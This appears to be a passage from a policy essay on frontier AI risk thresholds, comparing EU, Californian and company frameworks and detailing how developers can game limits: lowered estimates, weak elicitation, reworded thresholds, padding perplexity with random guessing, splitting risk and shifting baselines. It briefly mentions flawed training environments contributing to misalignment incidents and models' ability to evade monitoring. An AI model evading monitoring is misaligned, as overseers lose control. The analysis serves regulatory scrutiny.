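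The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is used. These are reasonable indicators of likelihood and severity, but the framework has no formula for combining the two. The Seoul commitments leave the choice of rule to each company. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, follows earlier risk standards in letting organisations set their own criteria. California's requirement that developers describe how their frameworks use international standards therefore doesn't impose a limit from those standards.

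### A, B and C under the two tests

Suppose the accidents of A, B and C are attacks that people carry out with a model's help, of kinds that both the European and the Californian rules cover. Four developers sign the EU code. Each has capability tiers and the safeguards that go with them, and the figures for A, B and C already count those safeguards. The first developer accepts any model whose safeguards match its tier. The others add a limit of their own, as the code allows:

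| What the developer adds to its tiers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Released | Released | Released |
| At most 5 expected deaths a year | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| At most a 1 in a million yearly chance of a million deaths | Released | Stopped | Released |
| At most a 1 in 100 yearly chance of 100 deaths | Stopped | Released | Released |

All four frameworks take the form the code requires, but they lead to four different sets of decisions. Every developer would have to justify its criteria, and the AI Office could object, perhaps because the last developer didn't set a stricter limit for a million deaths. But it would have to argue that the framework was inadequate, because the code sets no numerical limit for the developer to exceed.

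All three events are above California's severity floor. A's 1 in 10 chance is surely material, but B's 1 in 100,000 chance might not be. On a plain reading, the law could cover an accident that would kill 100 people but not one that would kill a million.

A court could avoid that result by borrowing from securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. Under this test, B's enormous toll could make up for its low probability. If the court multiplied the two, A, B and C would be equally material. SB 53 doesn't require this approach, but it would fit the law's purpose better than ignoring B.

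Either way, California would allow all three releases. The classification determines which risks the developer must cover in its framework and reports, but doesn't set a level of risk at which release becomes illegal.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

The EU code lets developers decide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that they must do so in advance, which prevents them from adjusting their tolerance to suit a particular release. This constraint is limited, because a developer can update its framework as long as it records how and why. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the new version.

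The main argument for having regulators set the limit is legitimacy. A developer's customers and shareholders get most of the direct benefit from a release, but B's million victims could be anywhere, and most of them would never have agreed to the risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues in its memo that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept. If only company executives make that decision, the definition would reflect only their tolerance. A common limit would also help with the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as a reason for loosening its policy, because a careful company could stop without letting a rival that accepts more risk take the lead.

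Leaving the choice to developers also makes their decisions hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that deciding what "safe" means, or when to stop testing, means taking a position as well as reporting a technical result. She proposes a public taxonomy that would require companies to disclose such choices without restricting them. This would probably be easier to adopt than a fixed limit, and it would show a regulator how much companies' risk tolerances differ. But a company could still disclose a very high tolerance and keep it.

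Developers can answer that they know far more about their models. They see test results and failures first, and a regulator could easily set a limit that is out of date or impossible to check, as the Dutch line for industrial sites would be for B. Governments are also short of people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the size of the EU's evaluation unit. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit, and a report by the non-profit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

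This argument strongly supports letting developers make the first estimate of how likely a harm is. Its support for letting them decide what likelihood is acceptable is much weaker, because no test of a model can answer that. British ministers didn't need to know every technical detail of the Canvey Island site to judge what chance of 50 deaths was tolerable. California's legislators likewise chose their thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion without access to any company's test results. They could have chosen a probability to go with those figures, though it would have been somewhat arbitrary, as the 50-person threshold is.

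Government control doesn't guarantee legitimacy, though. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration has taken control of frontier releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy, and decides which standards models must meet. If so, the public can't challenge those standards any more easily than a company's private risk tolerance. The argument for having regulators set the limit depends on a public process that lets the people who bear the risk see the limit and object to it.

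A law that set a public limit would also have to specify how to measure risk against it, including whether a developer's mean or median estimate counts, how large the safety margin must be, and who checks the work. The open letter to EU leaders calls for the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. That capacity would matter even more if the law fixed the limit, because developers could still choose the estimates compared with it.

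## How each rule can be gamed

A developer whose model is over a limit can make the model safer, or it can leave the model alone and change the estimate, the test, the wording of the threshold or the baseline for comparison. The second option is usually easier and doesn't require lying. The documented cases of gaming in frontier AI mostly concern gates. No leading developer has published a numerical ceiling on expected harm or on the probability of a disaster, so nobody could have caught a developer evading such a ceiling. Evidence about those rules has to come from other industries.

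### Low estimates

Suppose the estimate for release B comes from a chain of five stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance, which gives 1 in 100,000 a year. Under a limit of 1 in a million, B's developer needs a figure ten times lower. It gets one by putting every stage at 6.3% instead of 10%:

$$0.063^5\approx 0.00000099$$

A reviewer would struggle to show that 6.3% is wrong, because there is so little evidence about any of the stages. The same change would also cut B's expected harm from 10 deaths a year to 1.

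Honest estimates can also produce a low result if the developer chooses among them. Suppose five teams estimate the same probability, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low and has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth. The lowest of the five will typically be about a fifth of the true figure. A company that rechecks only the estimates it finds alarming will also drift toward low estimates, perhaps without noticing.

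Experts expect this kind of gaming. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score. Respondents also agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44), that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23), and that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (1.20), which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

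These are opinions about what could happen, and statements containing "can" and "may" are easy to agree with. The survey's question about whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release is more useful to a regulator. The average response was 0.00, mainly because respondents didn't trust the risk estimates. If exceeding a threshold doesn't automatically block release, a company has less reason to understate its risk estimates, but the threshold is also less likely to stop a dangerous model.

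In other industries, risk estimates can be compared with records of what happened. Banks report a daily trading loss that they should exceed on only about 1 day in 100, and a lower figure lets them hold less capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that banks' losses exceeded the reported figure more often in the quarter after their capital fell. Figures that cluster just under a limit are another warning sign. Ghanem and Zhang (2014) studied a decade of daily air pollution readings from Chinese cities and found suspiciously many readings just under the official cut-off for a clean day in about half the cities.

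Risk estimates can be far too low even when there is no formal limit to stay under. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

A bank regulator can catch a low figure within a year, because losses should exceed even an honest figure two or three times in that time. The record for B would not expose an estimate even a hundred times too low, because a decade would almost certainly still pass without an event.

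The better fix is to have a separate team estimate each stage, without telling it the limit or the other teams' figures. A team that doesn't know whether the total is too high can't aim for a convenient answer. The developer would also have to promise in advance to use every estimate it commissions and to compare the mean with the limit. SaferAI's method for cybercrime already divides an attack into stages, so this would not require a new kind of analysis. But separate estimates wouldn't remove a bias that all the teams share, and someone who sees the whole chain would still have to work out how the stages depend on one another.

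### Sharp edges in scores and orderings

A developer may be able to game a risk matrix by changing its estimates very slightly. On the five-by-five grid used earlier, release C scores 9, just over the company's limit of 8, and both of its figures are exactly on a boundary. If the assessors write 1 in 1,001 instead of 1 in 1,000, and 9,999 deaths instead of 10,000, C's score falls to 2 × 2 = 4.

A lexical ordering has the same weakness, and it matters more here because the first line alone can decide the ranking. B ranks last of the three releases because it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people or more. If its developer instead estimates 990,000 deaths, B's entry on that line becomes zero, and B moves ahead of C, which is more likely to kill at least 10,000.

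No public evidence shows an AI developer doing either of these things. Requiring the worse category whenever an estimate's plausible range crosses a boundary would partly fix the problem. For a harm as uncertain as B's, that would often mean going up two or three bands, which would give the developer a good reason to narrow the range with research.

### Weak tests and new wording

A capability gate relies on a test, and a developer that wants to avoid the threshold has a reason to test badly. Reviewing its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which help a model perform at its best. One was best-of-N, in which testers let the model try several times and keep the best answer. The other was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step.

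The effect can be large. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 20% of tries, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$$

so a gate set at 50% would catch the model under one procedure and miss it under the other. A patient attacker would get something closer to the 89%.

Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and said it now tracks such gaps. It also extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Both explanations are plausible, and the company reported the faults itself. But weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look safer than it is, so these mistakes don't cancel out over time.

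Developers can also change what the threshold says. The change log for Anthropic's policy is unusually complete, which makes the company the best-documented case and not necessarily the worst offender. Some of its smaller changes were:

| Date | Change | Direction | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter | Clarifies which abilities need more than the existing safeguards |
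| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from a security standard | Looser | A "minor" revision |
| April 2026 | Specified that "doubling" meant AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Narrower | Readers had pointed out the ambiguity |
| May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | To "better track the threat model of concern" |

The May 2025 change looks the worst. Anthropic's standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. A company may have a good reason to narrow a standard just before it has to meet it, but outsiders can't tell such a company from one that was going to miss the standard.

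The April 2026 clarification is easier to defend because the old text could be read either way, but Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach.

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is evidence against the suspicion that it rewords thresholds to avoid reaching them. METR's central estimate was just under the research threshold, so Anthropic could have said that it was still below. Instead, Zinner recounts, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then declared the threshold met in the next amendment of its prospectus. Anthropic may have had an extra reason to declare early, because investors can sue a company that hides a material risk.

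Setting a threshold in advance makes a gate harder to game only if the company can't easily change the threshold later. Publishing the changes helps. Anthropic posts marked-up comparisons for most recent versions, and its August Risk Report has a section on the thresholds it had updated since the previous report. Judging the next model under both the old wording and the new would help more. If the model stays below the threshold only under the new wording, the company has to defend the change knowing that it altered the result for that model. If the result is the same, the company can easily show that the rewording was harmless.

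### The perplexity debate

The capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November need a metric, and OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Constantin reports that the company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

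Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks and gets feedback. The error left after the first stage is the *pretraining loss*, *L*, and

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 5.5 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 5.5 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

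Four days after the proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called OpenAI's disclosure of its loss figures valuable, published Anthropic's own, and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on the reply, describes them.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

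Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity without making the model any weaker. Suppose the floor is 5.5 and a new model has a perplexity of 5.47. Its developer could mix the model's predictions with 5% random guessing, spread evenly over all possible next words. This would raise perplexity by up to about 5%, to roughly 5.76, which is above the floor. The model would still rank the words in the same order, so anyone who always takes its first choice would get the same answers. An inspector with full access might notice a trick this crude, but a developer could probably find subtler ones in how it trains the model.

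Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If so, developers could obey the limit and still build more dangerous models than they would have without it.

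Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but his comparison of OpenAI's own models is hard to dismiss. His objections apply less to Jakub Pachocki's original idea than to a limit on loss alone, because Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If each of these had to stay within its own limit, a developer would have to game all of them. But METR could estimate that speedup only roughly, even with extensive access to Anthropic's data. Nobody has yet adopted a limit on perplexity, so the gaming described here is hypothetical.

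### Splitting a risk until it fits

A developer can evade any rule with a limit, including a ceiling on expected harm, by narrowing what each assessment covers. Suppose the limit is 1 in a million. If it doesn't specify a period, B's developer can assess one month at a time, which lowers the chance from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 1.2 million a month. If the limit applies separately to each type of attack or each model, the developer can divide the risk until each part is under the limit, much as in Jackson and Smith's case of the two skiers.

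American rules for commercial rocket launches once had a limit of this kind. The FAA, which licenses the launches, caps the expected number of people outside the launch operation who will be killed or seriously injured. Few other limits enforced by safety regulators multiply likelihood by severity. Until 2016, the FAA set separate limits for falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast, each at 30 expected casualties per million launches. A launch with 29 from each source, or 87 in total, was therefore legal, while one with 35 from debris was illegal even if the other two sources posed no risk.

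The FAA replaced the three limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three risks combined. That is slightly more than the old limits added together, so the change didn't make launches safer by itself. But nobody can gain any longer by moving a risk from one category to another or by arguing for a fourth category. Companies can still split risk across launches. A company that launches 100 rockets a year at the limit can expect to injure or kill one person every hundred years, ten times as many as a company that launches 10.

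An AI regulator could go further and set one yearly limit for all of a company's models. Anthropic already assesses all its public models together in its Risk Reports, though without a numerical limit. It also has to include an internal model if that model poses certain risks significantly greater than those of models in an earlier report. Each new model is compared only with models already reported, so if risk rises slightly with each unreported model, Anthropic eventually has to include one.

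A combined limit again lets companies offset high risk in one area with low risk in another. A company with excellent defences against cyberattacks could let the risk from biological weapons use up the whole limit. Keeping a separate limit for each kind of harm underneath the combined one would prevent this, but would require more estimates.

### Marginal risk and the competitor clauses

A developer that can't lower its own risk can make its marginal risk look smaller by choosing a more dangerous baseline. Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This argument can be true for each company and still be misleading about their combined risk. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models without filters, and either model alone would raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty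 attack from 1 in a million to 5 in a million. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, although together they have made an attack five times as likely.

Small additions cause the same problem more slowly. If every new model may add 10% to whatever risk exists when it comes out, then after 25 releases the total has grown by a factor of

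$$1.1^{25}\approx 10.8$$

A world that started with a 1 in a million yearly chance of a million deaths now has a chance of about 1 in 92,000, slightly higher than B's, even though no release in the series raised the risk by more than a tenth. This is the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Nobody has measured whether it has happened, but the developers' policies allow for it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework stated that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other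 organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's clause works in the other direction. The company will delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past its research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The duty lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its November declaration probably satisfies the first condition. The second will rarely be met, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether such a scenario applies.

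The argument for such clauses is the collective action problem that Anthropic cited as its reason for rewriting its policy. Suppose rivals' models create a 5 in a million yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careful company's model adds 1 in a million. If the company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from 6 to 5. But if its customers move to the rivals and its safety research ends, the risk from the rivals' models might rise to 7, and stopping would have increased the total risk.

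This argument can be sound, depending on the numbers. In the example, it works only if the company's departure would raise the rivals' risk by more than 1 in a million, and nobody knows how to estimate that. The company making the estimate wants to stay in business, so its conflict of interest is at least as strong as when it estimates its own model's risk. Its rivals can also make the same argument about it.

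Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If a marginal analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the Risk Report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on marginal analysis, it must also explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These checks are useful, but Anthropic itself decides whether the total is high and whether the marginal analysis played a major role.

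An absolute baseline is a more direct fix. Anthropic already uses one in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which measures how much a model helps relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under that baseline, the twenty-fifth developer in the example would have to report that risk had grown almost elevenfold, not by 10%. But it would be unfair, and probably pointless, to make that developer answer for the other 24. An absolute baseline can show that the total risk is too high, but not who should reduce it. Only a regulator or an agreement among the companies could divide up the reductions.

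### Who checks

Outside review can help with any of the rules, because a reviewer can look for a skewed estimate, a weak test, a conveniently chosen scope or a drifting baseline. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), more strongly than with any other of the 98 statements. They preferred verification by accredited third parties (1.28) to verification by state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

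People in the private sector were less worried than the others about whether existing tests are good enough to support capability thresholds (0.67 versus 1.46). They may know the tests better or have more to lose from doubts about them. The private-sector group included people from outside AI companies, so the difference isn't good evidence about what developers think.

Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers address the obvious conflicts of interest. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, its survival shouldn't depend entirely on work from AI developers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice. But the policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and its public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic also picks the candidates, so a reviewer that hopes for access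 again has some reason to be lenient. A regulator that assigned reviewers would remove that incentive.

Review also leaves the public dependent on the reviewer's word. After METR assessed the acceleration of research at Anthropic, it could freely share its main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the material could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate concern when faster progress is the danger. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Without that right, readers could have assumed that the published evidence was all the evidence.
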